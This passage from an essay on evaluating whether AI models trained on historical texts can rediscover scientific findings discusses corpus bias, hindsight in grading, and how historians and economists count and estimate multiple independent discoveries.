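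The bias may be small in other kinds of reading. In *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026), six families of language models read historical texts, most of them in German, and estimated how warm or cold the weather was. Their estimates had a statistically significant bias related to the century of the text, but the trend explained only 1% to 5% of the variation in their errors. Judging whether a vague sentence anticipates quantum theory leaves much more room for interpretation than judging whether a winter was cold.

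Testers cannot avoid the problem by having a modern model compare the probabilities of different answers. On some of the longer questions in *Chronologic*, models trained mainly on recent text can score worse than random guessing, possibly because they assign a higher probability to modern wording than to authentic old wording.

A better safeguard is to mix real texts from the period with the model's answers. If Stokes's paper on X-rays earns 4 points out of 10 for anticipating light quanta, then a model that earns 4 points has done nothing new. The tester could also ask a physicist who does not know the target to work out what each answer predicts. For the photoelectric effect, an answer would get credit only if the physicist could use it to predict how the electrons' energy changes when the light's frequency doubles.

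Hindsight is easiest to keep out of the grading when the target is a formula. Zhou and colleagues compared the agents' formulas with exact values at 250 test points, which leaves little room for generous grading. Such a comparison helps less when the discovery is a new interpretation, as with Einstein's reading of Lorentz's equations, because someone has to decide which explanation an answer resembles.

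### What libraries and archives kept

In 1845 the Scottish physicist John James Waterston sent the Royal Society a paper explaining the behaviour of gases by the motion of their molecules. A referee dismissed it as nonsense, and the Society published only a short abstract. The manuscript stayed in the archives until Lord Rayleigh found it and had it published in 1892, by which time other physicists had developed the theory without it.

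A corpus of texts written before 1850 could include Waterston's paper, correctly dated and with no later additions, even though almost nobody in 1850 could have read it. The paper is available now only because Rayleigh recognised its importance. Many rejected papers that nobody later found important are missing from such a corpus.

Reprinting has a similar effect. Publishers collect the papers of famous scientists, libraries keep several editions, and volunteers transcribe the books that interest them. Liu took the training texts for Lüshi-1840 from open transcriptions, so a book could be included only if someone had already transcribed it. If a line of research was 1% of what physicists read at the time but is 5% of the corpus, the model learns to overestimate its prominence, which can make a later discovery look like the natural next step.

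A training corpus can also underrepresent failed theories. In the late nineteenth century many physicists worked on mechanical models of the ether, and some thought that atoms were vortices in it. Anyone who wanted to develop relativity or quantum theory had to get past these ideas. A corpus with too little of this work spares the model some of the period's false leads.

The bias is probably smaller in very large collections, because mass scanning projects worked through library shelves regardless of whether the books had proved right. It is probably larger in small collections assembled for a purpose, such as the physics texts Hla added at the end of pretraining. Nobody seems to have measured the bias in either kind of collection.

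Builders could check a corpus against lists made at the time. The Royal Society's *Catalogue of Scientific Papers* covers the nineteenth century, and *Science Abstracts* began summarising new work in physics in 1898. If the catalogue lists twenty papers on vortex atoms for every one on a topic that later proved important, but the corpus has only two for every one, the builders could look for the missing papers or give more weight to those they have. They should also remove papers that were unpublished at the cutoff. These steps would correct the proportions of published science, but they would not supply papers that no longer exist or the letters and conversations in which much of the science took shape.

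### Problems known to have answers

Even a neutral question provides a clue if the model can assume that the answer is interesting. Around 1900, astronomers knew that both Mercury and the Moon departed from their predicted paths. Explaining Mercury's drift required a new theory of gravity, while the Moon's departures came mostly from irregularities in the Earth's rotation, which astronomers used to measure time. A rediscovery test would naturally include Mercury and leave out the Moon.

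Battleday and Gershman regard choosing and formulating the problem as the hard part of science. They consider solving it the easy part, though not trivial, because it is much clearer what to do once someone has decided what needs explaining. In a rediscovery test, whoever sets the problem has already chosen and formulated it for the system.

Knowing that an answer exists also affects how long a tester lets a system try. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) includes a rediscovery benchmark of 40 research problems that people have already solved. The models must produce proofs that a computer can check. Without web access, they solved between 0 and 3 problems. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the GPT models typically stopped within five minutes, though they had three hours. When the procedure made the models continue, the best result rose to 7. A tester who knows that a problem has been solved has good reason to insist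 on another attempt, while a scientist with an open problem has to decide whether another attempt is worth the time.

Adding old puzzles that were solved without a new theory, such as the one about the Moon, would stop a system from assuming that every puzzle needs one. The system would still be given a short list of puzzles that someone had judged worth including. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that the strongest evidence comes from problems nobody has solved yet, provided the testers record the question, the available information and all human help before they know the result. Using unsolved problems removes hindsight, but testers then lack the known answer and the historical record that make a rediscovery test useful.

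A compromise is to let the system choose its own questions from old evidence. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) proposes generating questions from literature published before a cutoff and judging them by later work. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes an astronomy pilot in which simply prompting a language model did not reliably find good problems. A program without a language model searched the literature for conflicting claims, untested premises and results that depended on a single method. It did better on whether later work resolved its questions.

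That program could not have remembered the answers, because it had no training text to learn them from. But the grading still relies on hindsight. A question gets credit if astronomers later took it up, which depends on funding, instruments and fashion as well as how good the question was. Testers could ask specialists to rate the questions that nobody pursued, but those specialists would know what astronomy has found since.

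## When two discoveries count as the same and as independent

Most of what historians know about how often discoveries coincide comes from lists. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published one with 148 entries, according to AcaWiki's summary of their paper *Are Inventions Inevitable?* Robert Merton studied 264 multiple discoveries for a 1961 paper, and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton used a list of 579 for a 1979 study. A typical entry names a finding, the people who made it and the dates. Ogburn and Thomas list several claimants each for the telescope, the steamboat and the conservation of energy.

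The number of names these lists give for a target depends on the judgment of whoever wrote the entry, who had to decide that these people found the same thing and that none of them got it from another. A slightly different decision can reduce the count from a dozen to two.

### Merton's thesis

Merton used his list to argue for a general view of science, which has four steps:

1. Many of the discoveries on record are multiples.
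2. The record misses many more, because scientists who see a result in print usually drop their own work on it.
3. A discovery with only one name attached may therefore be a multiple that publication cut short.
4. So all discoveries are potential multiples, and it is the true singletons that need a special explanation.

One piece of evidence is the work of Henry Cavendish, who died in 1810 leaving many findings unpublished. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on Merton, recounts his point that other scientists repeated these discoveries without knowing of Cavendish's work. One was the law of electrical resistance that Georg Ohm published in 1827, which anyone compiling a list in 1850 would have entered as a singleton. Merton also collected reports from scientists who had abandoned a project after someone else published, and pointed to the old custom of leaving sealed, dated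 notes with an academy. Merton and his collaborator Elinor Barber found at least 32 discoveries in some 400 of Lord Kelvin's papers that Kelvin later learned others had made too.

This is good evidence that some singletons are interrupted multiples, but the last step is the claim that all of them are, at least potentially. That is hard to refute, since a defender can always say that publication came too soon for anyone else to get there. Merton half conceded this, calling the thesis an "apparently incorrigible hypothesis" (quoted in Whitty, 2018, *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*). Its one prediction is that historians will keep finding second discoverers in old notebooks and letters. But if one person made a discovery and lost it, and nobody ever made it again, historians would have nothing to find. The sealed notes only show that scientists were afraid of being beaten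 to a result.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had identified well. Historians know who succeeded but usually not how many others tried and failed. This matters for calibration because a list of multiple discoveries shows the same two names whether three people tried or three hundred, even though the discovery was much easier if only three tried.

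### Twelve discoverers of energy conservation

The best-studied multiple discovery is the conservation of energy, the principle that energy can change form, for instance from motion to heat, while the total stays the same. In a 1959 paper, the historian Thomas Kuhn named twelve people who had independently grasped essential parts of it, most of them in the 1830s and 1840s. They had not all said the same thing, and Kuhn divided them into groups in a passage that Kipnis (2014) quotes in *Thermodynamics and Mechanical Equivalent of Heat*.

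| What they announced | Who |
|---|---|
| Heat and work convert into each other at a fixed rate, with a figure for the rate | Carnot, Séguin, Holtzmann, Hirn |
| All of nature shows a single "force", which changes form but cannot be created or destroyed | Mohr, Grove, Faraday, Liebig |
| A general principle together with quantitative applications | Mayer, Joule, Colding, Helmholtz |

Sadi Carnot and Michael Faraday share no row of this table, but a list that says only "conservation of energy" would credit both. Kuhn titled his paper *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery*, but he wrote that what happened was really "the rapid and often disorderly emergence of the experimental and conceptual elements" of the later theory. He could still treat the twelve as contributors to one discovery because he knew which theory came next. Bevilacqua, in *History and Meaning of the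 Principle of Energy Conservation*, quotes his justification: "Energy is conserved; nature behaves that way". Kragh (2009), in *Conservation and controversy*, goes further and holds that even Robert Mayer and James Joule can be seen to have discovered the same thing only in hindsight.

Kragh's subject, the Danish engineer Ludvig Colding, is the hardest case. Colding began with a religious conviction that the forces of nature could not perish. In 1843 he reported experiments in which the heat from friction was proportional to the work done, a result similar to Joule's. But Colding also counted thinking among the forces, and in 1856 he concluded that the supply of natural forces must be shrinking as intellectual life developed. He therefore expected the total of heat, motion and electricity to shrink, which contradicts the conservation of energy as we know it. Katzir (2019), in *Employment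 Before Formulation*, reports the historian Kenneth Caneva's argument that Colding had no concept of energy at all.

The measurements are much easier to compare than the theories. Colding's 1847 figure was 3.7 joules of work for each calorie of heat. Carnot's, in notes first published in 1878, comes to about 3.6. In 1845 Joule used falling weights to turn a paddle wheel in water. Bowler and Morus (2020), in *The Conservation of Energy*, give his result in pounds and feet, which converts to about 4.8. The modern value is 4.2. All three men were measuring the same quantity, regardless of how they interpreted it.

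Kipnis went through about 200 papers and books from the three decades after Mayer's and Joule's first announcements. By far the most common concept in them was the mechanical equivalent of heat, the exchange rate that Colding, Carnot and Joule had estimated, while energy conservation was rarely mentioned. So the entry in the lists seems broader than what physicists of the period mostly discussed.

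The number of people who discovered energy conservation depends on the criteria. Twelve people count if discovering an essential part is enough, eight if they had to connect heat and work quantitatively, and four if they also had to state a general principle. Leaving out Colding, on Caneva's argument, reduces the four to three. Kuhn noted that Hermann von Helmholtz knew of the others' work, so requiring independence leaves Mayer and Joule.

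The number could also go up. Katzir shows that from the late 1810s scientists such as Augustin Fresnel and André-Marie Ampère derived new results by arguing that power cannot come from nothing, without stating a general law. Other historians reject the counting altogether. Yehuda Elkana argued that the supposed co-discoverers were solving different problems. Crosbie Smith argued that energy physics was something William Thomson and his British colleagues constructed, not a truth that several people happened to find.

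### When different ideas give the same results

Newton and Leibniz also started from different ideas. Newton imagined a curve as the path of a moving point and asked how fast its coordinates change. Leibniz worked with infinitely small differences between neighbouring values. For the curve y = x², their rules look like this:

Newton: ẏ = 2xẋ

Leibniz: dy = 2x dx

For the curve y = x², Newton's method gives ẏ = 2xẋ and Leibniz's gives dy = 2x dx. Dividing the first by ẋ and the second by dx gives the same slope, 2x. Both men also understood that finding slopes and finding areas are inverse operations. Their basic concepts differed, but a mathematician can translate problems from one system to the other and get the same answers, which is a good reason to call the calculus a multiple discovery.

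The theory of computation is a more revealing example because mathematicians have proved that the separate discoveries are equivalent. In 1936 Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and Emil Post each published a precise account of what it means to calculate by following fixed rules. Church used the lambda calculus, a notation for building and simplifying functions. Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Post described a worker who moves along a row of boxes and marks or empties them. *Displacing Science* (2024) calls the lambda calculus and the Turing machine fundamentally different concepts that serve the same purpose. Turing added an appendix to his paper showing that his definition and Church's cover exactly the same functions, and Post's turned out to cover them too.

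If the finding is a correct definition of what can be computed, Church, Turing and Post all discovered it. If it is the theorem that no mechanical procedure can decide every question of logic, only Church and Turing did, because Post did not prove this in his paper. If it is a convincing argument that the definition captures everything a person could calculate by rule, Turing may be the only discoverer. The logician Kurt Gödel was unpersuaded by Church's proposal but accepted Turing's analysis. Proving two definitions equivalent shows that they agree, but not that they were equally hard to find or equally convincing.

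*Displacing Science* also treats John von Neumann's and John Nash's versions of game theory as the same concepts presented differently, but Nash's is more general. Von Neumann's 1928 theorem deals with two players whose interests are completely opposed. Nash's 1950 equilibrium gives the same answer for those games but also covers games with many players and partly shared interests. An AI system that reached von Neumann's theorem would have found a special case of Nash's result, and testers shouldn't credit it with the rest.

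### What makes a discovery independent

No two scientists are fully independent, since they have read many of the same books. For calibration, their discoveries count as independent if neither scientist learned the finding, or a step that made it much easier to reach, from the other.

The Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears in formulas for adding up powers, are one of the clearest cases of independent discovery. Takakazu Seki's account was published in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli's in Switzerland in 1713, both posthumously. Whitty cites a study of possible contacts between the two mathematical cultures that concluded the discoveries were independent. At the other extreme, Joseph Wedderburn and Leonard Dickson were at the same institution and in close contact when they proved a theorem about finite number systems, now known as Wedderburn's theorem. The fact that both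 proved it is therefore little evidence of whether a mathematician elsewhere would have found it.

Letters and conversations between discoverers make independence harder to judge in many cases. In 1676 Newton wrote two letters to Leibniz about his methods, and Leibniz read one of Newton's manuscripts in London. Historians still regard Leibniz's calculus as independent, mainly because his dated notes show that he had worked out the essentials in 1675.

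At least three men have a legitimate claim to discovering oxygen, as Kuhn writes in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of his 1962 book on scientific revolutions, but their discoveries were neither all the same nor all independent. Carl Scheele in Sweden and Joseph Priestley in England each made the gas without knowing of the other's work. Both explained it by the old theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier recognised that burning things take the gas up, but Priestley had told him about it over dinner in Paris in 1774. So preparing the gas is a multiple, while the explanation that made it important came only from Lavoisier, with the help of what Priestley had told him.

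How much contact the pioneers of energy conservation had with one another is still in dispute. *Kuhn Revisited*, the abstract of a conference talk given in July 2026, expands Kuhn's list of pioneers from twelve to twenty. It reports that nearly all of them were in contact with some of the others or knew of their relevant work, and that Mayer's papers of 1842 and 1845 were much more widely known than historians had thought. This weakens the case for independence, but it matters when each pioneer learned of the others' work. Colding referred to Mayer and Joule in an 1850 paper, but according to Kragh he knew of neither in 1843.

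Researchers can also work independently of one another yet all depend on the same recent advance. Three separate proofs of a theorem about Moufang loops (algebraic structures similar to groups) appeared around 2003. Whitty points out that all three relied on a 70-page classification that Peter Kleidman published in 1987. The theorem could be proved in 2003, but that is very weak evidence of how close mathematicians were to proving it in 1980.

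Testers could easily make this mistake with Turing's 1936 paper on computation, which Levine and colleagues suggested as a target for talkie. Church and Post also described computation that year, but all three wrote after Gödel published his incompleteness theorems in 1931, just after talkie's cutoff, and Turing and Church built directly on his methods. Their work therefore doesn't show that the target was within reach in 1930. It may have been, since Post had reached related ideas on his own in the early 1920s, but that is evidence from only one person.

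### The case against the lists

Critics of Merton's thesis have long argued that vague descriptions inflate the lists of simultaneous discoveries. In 1966 the economist Jacob Schmookler objected that many entries give one name to a whole class of different inventions. For example, Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history that names 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison. Many of those bulbs burned out quickly or needed too much current to light a city. If the entry read "a long-lasting bulb with a high-resistance filament, suitable for a public electricity supply", most of the 23 inventors would no longer qualify.

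Don Patinkin, another economist, proposed a stricter criterion in 1983, crediting people with a discovery only if it was the central message of their work, something they stressed and followed up. He concluded that the economists usually said to have anticipated John Maynard Keynes's theory of employment had not done so. The criterion helps with cases like X-rays. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, describes how two men in Philadelphia made an X-ray picture years before Wilhelm Röntgen and filed it away, and how William Crookes saw photographic plates fog near his apparatus. They had encountered the effect, but it would be odd to say they discovered it.

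Stricter criteria would not answer an objection that the sociologist Augustine Brannigan raised in 1981. He argued that a discovery is a status that a scientific community grants afterwards. On his account, Gregor Mendel was studying hybrid plants, and became the founder of genetics only when biologists in 1900 cited him while sorting out who had priority. If he is right, the lists record how scientists later settled their disputes, and scientists created "the same discovery" by settling them.

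Mendel's paper and papers from 1900 both report a three-to-one ratio among the offspring of crossed peas. Anyone can compare the ratios without deciding what Mendel was trying to do or whether he thought of himself as a geneticist. Patinkin's criterion suits a historian assigning credit but is too strict for calibration. An economist who worked out Keynes's central idea in a footnote and then ignored it would still have shown that the idea was within reach, provided the footnote contained the reasoning and not just a sentence that sounds like Keynes.

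Schmookler's objection is the most damaging, and Simonton himself came to accept that many supposed duplicates are far from identical. The objection is much weaker in mathematics, where the finding is often a single theorem. Around 1930, Kazimierz Kuratowski in Poland and two Americans, Orrin Frink and Paul Smith, determined exactly which networks cannot be drawn on a flat sheet without crossing lines. Whitty adds that mathematicians in Moscow and Vienna knew the result too. But even theorems can have loose duplicates, such as Leonid Levin's counterpart to Stephen Cook's famous 1971 theorem on problems that seem to have no fast solution, which is only roughly equivalent to Cook's.

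Some researchers now use citations to decide whether two discoveries are the same. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes a rule used by Michaël Bikard, who treats two papers as the same discovery if later authors frequently cite them in the same parenthesis. This relies on the judgement of many specialists instead of one list-maker, but it can only find people whose published work others noticed. Colding's memoir of 1843, for example, stayed unpublished for thirteen years and then appeared in Danish.

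*Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) uses a looser rule. It counts papers as functionally equivalent, and so as multiples, if they build on the same older paper and displace it, meaning that later authors cite the new paper instead of the old one. But two papers could displace the same predecessor by correcting different mistakes in it. The study also finds that its multiples are not independent of one another, so they are poor evidence that unconnected people would reach the same result.

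### One standard for people and machines

Graders of AI answers face the same choice between loose and strict descriptions. Suppose a model trained on nineteenth-century text answers a question about the photoelectric effect by writing that light travels in separate packets, and that a brighter lamp sends out more of them. The answer is invented, though Hla reported some in a similar vein. Whether it matches Einstein's proposal of 1905 depends on what the grader compares:

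- Words: "Packets" would satisfy a modern reader, and probably a keyword search too. But Newton's particles of light might also pass, while Einstein's own paper would fail a search for "photon", a term that physicists adopted in the late 1920s.
- Mechanism: In the simplest case Einstein described, one electron absorbs one whole portion of the light's energy. The model has the portions but doesn't say how they act on electrons, so it deserves part of the credit.
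- Prediction: Einstein's theory implies that the electrons' maximum energy rises in a straight line with the frequency of the light, and that below a certain frequency no electrons come out however bright the lamp is. The model never mentions frequency. It can account for brighter light releasing more electrons, but the question had already supplied that fact.
- Equation: In modern notation, the maximum energy of an electron is hν − W, where h is Planck's constant, ν is the frequency and W is the energy needed to leave the metal. The model has nothing like it. (Einstein wrote the formula with different constants, so a grader should look for an equivalent and not for these symbols.)

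These standards don't form a simple scale from easy to hard. Robert Millikan's 1916 measurements confirmed the equation, but he considered the idea of light quanta reckless. He accepted the equation and its predictions without the mechanism, and a model could do the same.

The choice of standard also affects how close other people seem to have come to a discovery. In lectures at Yale in 1903, the physicist J. J. Thomson suggested that the front of an X-ray wave is made up of intense specks with gaps between them, and he came to think of light the same way. If the finding is "light comes in packets", Thomson was close to it before Einstein, and it looks like a fairly near target for a rediscovery test. If the finding is the relation between frequency and energy, Einstein is the only person known to have reached it independently.

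A test must therefore judge the model and the historical record by the same standard. If testers accept "packets" from the model but search the record for the equation, the model will seem to have matched something only Einstein achieved, when it did about as well as Thomson. Conversely, if they count all twelve of Kuhn's pioneers but require Helmholtz's mathematics from the model, they will conclude that it failed at something a dozen people managed.

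Testers can avoid both errors by writing the finding as a few separate claims before the run, then checking every historical claimant and every answer against them. "Light carries its energy in localised portions" and "the electrons' energy rises linearly with frequency" would be two targets, each with its own list of discoverers. If the list for energy conservation includes Ampère, who used the idea without stating it, then a model that uses it correctly should pass too. If a model offers forty explanations and one is right, testers should count it only if they would also count a scientist who mentioned the idea once and moved on.

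A question that tells the model which classical assumption to drop helps it at least as much as Priestley helped Lavoisier. Testers who refuse to count Lavoisier as an independent discoverer because of his dinner with Priestley in Paris should not count a model given that question either.

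## How often findings are made more than once

The 264 multiples on Merton's list date from 1600 to 1950, and nobody has counted the findings from those years that had a single discoverer. The list therefore can't show whether multiples make up half of all findings or one in a thousand. Estimating the share requires a collection of findings that weren't selected for being multiples. Estimates from several studies that used such collections range from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 20, largely because the studies count different things as duplicates.

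### Asking scientists

The sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 American mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in the spring of 1966 and reported the results in *Competition in Science* (1974). Of those who answered, 63% said somebody else had published their discovery first at least once, and 16% said this had happened more than once. These details come from Clancy's review, which covers most of the studies described here.

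These are shares of scientists, and a scientist may work on dozens of projects. The more useful figure is the 1.2% who said somebody had already beaten them to it in their current research. Clancy assumes the average respondent was halfway through a project, so he doubles the figure to about 2.5% per project.

That figure may be too low, because a scientist who had dropped a project after a rival published would no longer count it as current research. But it may also be too high, because respondents decided for themselves what counted as the same discovery, and some may have included a rival who published only part of their result.

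### Proteins with two sets of discoverers

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require them to upload each structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps the structure hidden until the paper appears, usually two to six months later. A second team that uploads its own version of the structure during those months can't have copied the first one from the archive.

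Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these dates to find races, in which two or more teams finished structures of the same protein, or a close relative, before any of them had made theirs public. In 2013, for example, a team in Irvine, California, and a team in Leiden uploaded structures of the same pair of joined proteins one week apart. The Irvine team's structure came out first, and the Leiden team wrote in its paper that the two were essentially identical. The archive also releases structures that are never published in a paper, so Hill and Stein could count teams that lost a race and gave up on publishing.

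Of 67,297 projects between 1999 and 2017, 3,279 took part in 1,611 races, which is just under 5%. The chance that a project would lose such a race was 2.9%. (Clancy gives 2.9% as the share of proteins with more than one discoverer, but in the published paper it is the chance of losing.)

The method misses many near-duplicates. Teams usually take one or two years to get from their experimental data to a finished structure, so a team that was six months behind when its rival published doesn't count. Hill and Stein also left out near-ties, including pairs of papers that a journal published together, because they wanted a clear winner. The method may also overcount, because they treated proteins as the same if their sequences were at least 50% similar, although they got similar results when they required identical sequences.

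Scientists expect far more duplication than the archive shows. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project, and to estimate the chance that a rival would publish first. The average answer was 27%, but rivals published first on only 8% of comparable projects in the archive. The biologists may have had looser kinds of overlap in mind, but the gap is a reason to be careful with surveys like Hagstrom's.

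The main limitation for calibration is that the study measures only how often two teams complete the same known task at almost the same time. Everybody in the field knew that these proteins had a shape, and 91% of the structures came from X-ray crystallography. The study is therefore a better guide to a target like the structure of DNA than to one like general relativity, where much of the work was deciding what the task was.

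### New words, paired papers and patents

Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, looked for duplicate discoveries by tracking new technical terms. They searched 6,456 papers by people connected with evolutionary medicine, which applies evolutionary biology to health, for terms that first appeared there between 2007 and 2011. According to Clancy, of the 3,488 new terms that reappeared in at least one later year, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks 2% to 3% is more realistic because some authors used a new term in several of their own papers.

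Painter and colleagues then examined five terms that had stayed in use every year. They came from 22 papers, 19 of which counted as independent because they shared no authors with the other papers introducing the same term and did not cite them. But one of the five terms is "triglyceride", the ordinary name for the main component of body fat. Five papers introduced it to the collection in 2009, including a study of lung development in newborn rats and a study of diet and disease in Samoans. These papers used the same word without making the same discovery, so the 5.6% is weak evidence about the kind of multiples that matter for a rediscovery test.

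Michaël Bikard's collection comes closer to real duplicates. It contains 10,927 pairs of papers that later authors tend to cite side by side, drawn from the 29.3 million papers in the medical database PubMed. Even if no paper belongs to two pairs, fewer than one paper in a thousand has a twin. But Bikard's program could detect a pair only if each paper had at least five citations and the program had access to the full text of at least three articles citing both. Nobody knows how many of the 29.3 million papers could have met those conditions. If one in ten could, about 0.7% of eligible papers have a twin, and if one in a hundred could, about 7% do. As Bikard explains in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, researchers also need to measure how similar the twins are, and his dataset includes four measures for this.

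Patents give the lowest figure. Until 2013, American law awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else had applied earlier. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office could open a case called an interference to decide who had been first. Clancy compares the 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014 with some 6.3 million applications from the corresponding years. Even if every decision concerned a true duplicate, the rate would be about 0.02%, or one in 4,700.

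The same office's records of rejected applications give a much higher figure. Of 1.4 million patents issued between 1999 and 2007, examiners cited about 14% when they rejected somebody's later application as not new. Many rejected applicants eventually get a patent by claiming less, so Clancy estimates that at most 8% of the patents had a real reinvention within about a decade. This is nearly 400 times the figure from interferences. An interference required two competing claims at about the same time and a dispute that lasted until the office decided it, which excludes most duplicates. A rejection requires only an overlap, so some of these cases may be copies by applicants who had read the earlier patent.

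### When rivals could not read each other's work

Once a finding is published, others are less likely to make it independently, which lowers the count of repeated discoveries. Wars and closed borders partly prevent this. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, during which journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The titles of the two sides' papers became less alike with each year of the war. If science had simply followed from what everyone already knew, researchers on both sides should have gone on making much the same discoveries.

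The war also gave scientists different problems to work on, and similar titles are only a rough sign of similar findings. A more specific example comes from the end of the Cold War, when the American mathematician Persi Diaconis got help from a Soviet mathematician on a problem he had been stuck on for 20 years. Diaconis had already asked everyone in the United States who might know the answer, but the Soviet mathematician's colleagues had done a great deal of work on such problems. We can't estimate a rate from one case, but it suggests that one group of specialists can miss a result for decades when it is within reach of another.

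### Findings that people expect to matter

The averages combine ordinary and important findings, which differ greatly in how often they are made more than once. In the protein data, papers from races received 26 citations in their first five years, and papers without a rival received 17. The chance of losing a race was also above average, at 8%, in the comparison group for the survey, which Hill and Stein built around papers in *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*.

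Citations come after the discovery, so they are an imperfect measure of what scientists expected beforehand. For example, a race could draw attention to a protein and raise its citations. Clancy describes a companion study in which Hill and Stein avoided this problem by predicting each protein's citations only from what scientists could have known before they started, such as how many papers had already appeared about it and whether it occurs in humans. Proteins with higher predicted citations attracted more teams. The most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

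Similarly, in Hagstrom's survey, scientists whose work was cited more often were more likely to report that someone had beaten them to a discovery, even after he adjusted for how many papers they had published. Patent examiners also cited valuable patents more often when rejecting later applications, though this may be because valuable patents attract more imitators.

Clancy distinguishes between findings whose importance scientists can see in advance and findings whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Many scientists will look for the first kind, so another discoverer is likely, but there may have been hardly anyone else looking for the second. This matters for choosing targets for rediscovery tests, because the famous findings they use can be of either kind.

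By 1952 the structure of DNA was recognised as an important problem, and groups in London, Cambridge and California were working on it. Gravity was not a popular subject before 1915, and Max Planck is said to have advised Einstein against working on it. The lack of a second discoverer of general relativity may therefore mean that the theory was very hard to find, that almost nobody tried, or both. It would be stronger evidence of difficulty if a hundred physicists had spent those years looking for a new theory of gravity.

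### Blindfolded people picking apples

Researchers have also tried to estimate from the lists themselves how common multiples are. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared possible findings to 1,000 apples on a tree, and scientists' attempts to 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one. Some apples are grasped by one person, some by two or three, and over a third by no one. Simonton developed the idea in the late 1970s.

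If there are many independent attempts and each has a small chance of success, the number of discoverers per finding follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e⁻ᵐ mᵏ / k!

Here P(k) is the share of possible findings with exactly k discoverers, and m is the average number of discoverers per possible finding. The lists leave out singletons, but this doesn't prevent anyone from estimating m, because the formula also fixes the ratios between the larger groups:

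triples / doubles = m / 3

quadruples / triples = m / 4

Merton's list has 179 doubles and 51 triples, so the first ratio gives m = 3 × 51 / 179 ≈ 0.85. If the model is right, each later ratio should give about the same value. The table shows the results for Merton's list and Simonton's list of 579, alongside those expected from Price's apples.

| Discoverers | Price's apples (m = 1) | Merton's list | m implied | Simonton's list | m implied |
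|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 184 | 179 | – | 449 | – |
| 3 | 61 | 51 | 0.85 | 104 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 | 1.33 | 18 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 1.76 | 7 | 1.94 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 | – | 1 | – |

Price's apple model fits Merton's doubles, triples and quadruples well, but m rises from row to row in Merton's list. The rise from 0.85 to 1.33 could be chance, since there are only 17 quadruples. The 11 findings with six or more discoverers are much harder to explain, because even the value of m that best fits the whole list, about 1.4, predicts only two such findings. In Simonton's list, m is steady until it rises at the quintuples, and there are only seven of those.

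### Counting what nobody found

The attraction of the model is that it also gives numbers for what the lists leave out:

singletons = doubles × 2 / m

findings never made = doubles × 2 / m²

These numbers depend heavily on m. With the first value from Merton's list, 0.85, the 179 doubles imply about 420 singletons and 490 available findings that nobody made. With the second value from the same list, 1.33, they imply about 270 singletons and 200 missed findings.

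Both estimates also wrongly assume that the list is complete for some definite class of findings. With m = 1 there should be one double for every two singletons. In the protein data, where the singletons are on record, there were 1,611 races and 64,018 projects without a rival, or about 1 to 40. Many of those projects were on proteins whose close relatives somebody had already solved, but even if each of the archive's 30,153 groups of similar proteins counts as one finding, the ratio is only about 1 to 18. An m near 1 might be right for the famous findings that people put on lists, but it is far too high for science in general.

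The model's good fit at the top of the table counts against Merton's view that discoveries are inevitable, although some readers have taken it as support. With m = 1, the model implies that 37% (e⁻¹) of possible findings are never made. If discoveries were close to inevitable, m would have to be much larger. With m = 5, fewer than 1% of findings would go unmade, about 3% would be singletons, and findings with four or five discoverers would be the most common. But in both lists, doubles outnumber triples by more than three to one. Simonton therefore treated the pattern as evidence for the role of chance.

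Publication keeps m low, as a defender of Merton could point out, so m measures how often people completed a discovery before news of it spread, not how often they would have completed it eventually. The Poisson fit therefore supports neither side, since the same low m could come from a finding that few people could make or from one that many people were about to make when the first paper appeared.

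### Long tails

A simple explanation for the rise in m is that some findings have more discoverers on average than others. Suppose that 900 possible findings have a mean of 0.5 discoverers each, and another 100, which many people are looking for, have a mean of 3. Each group follows the Poisson formula exactly. But if m is calculated from successive ratios in a combined list of multiples, it comes out as 1.1, then 2.2, then 2.8. It rises because most of the doubles come from the larger group, while nearly all the quintuples come from the smaller one.

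This mixture produces more findings with many discoverers than a single Poisson distribution does. It also fits the evidence that scientists crowd around problems they expect to matter. However, the people who compile lists may also inflate the share of such findings by favoring discoveries with many claimants, which make better stories. Vague entries, such as the light bulb with its 23 inventors, inflate it too.

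In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu report long-tailed distributions in four collections of multiple discoveries: Merton's 264, a later list of 1,434 by Simonton, 880 from the Protein Data Bank, and 624 from a database of journal articles. They conclude that Merton was wrong about the Poisson distribution but right that discoveries are inevitable.

For the last collection, they used the disruption index, which measures how far a paper has displaced the work it was built on:

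D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nⱼ is the number that cite both, and Nₖ is the number that cite only the references. For example, if these counts were 80, 20 and 100, D would be (80 − 20) / 200 = 0.3. Most papers score near or below zero. Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, and grouped those that shared the same most-cited reference. They treat each group as a multiple.

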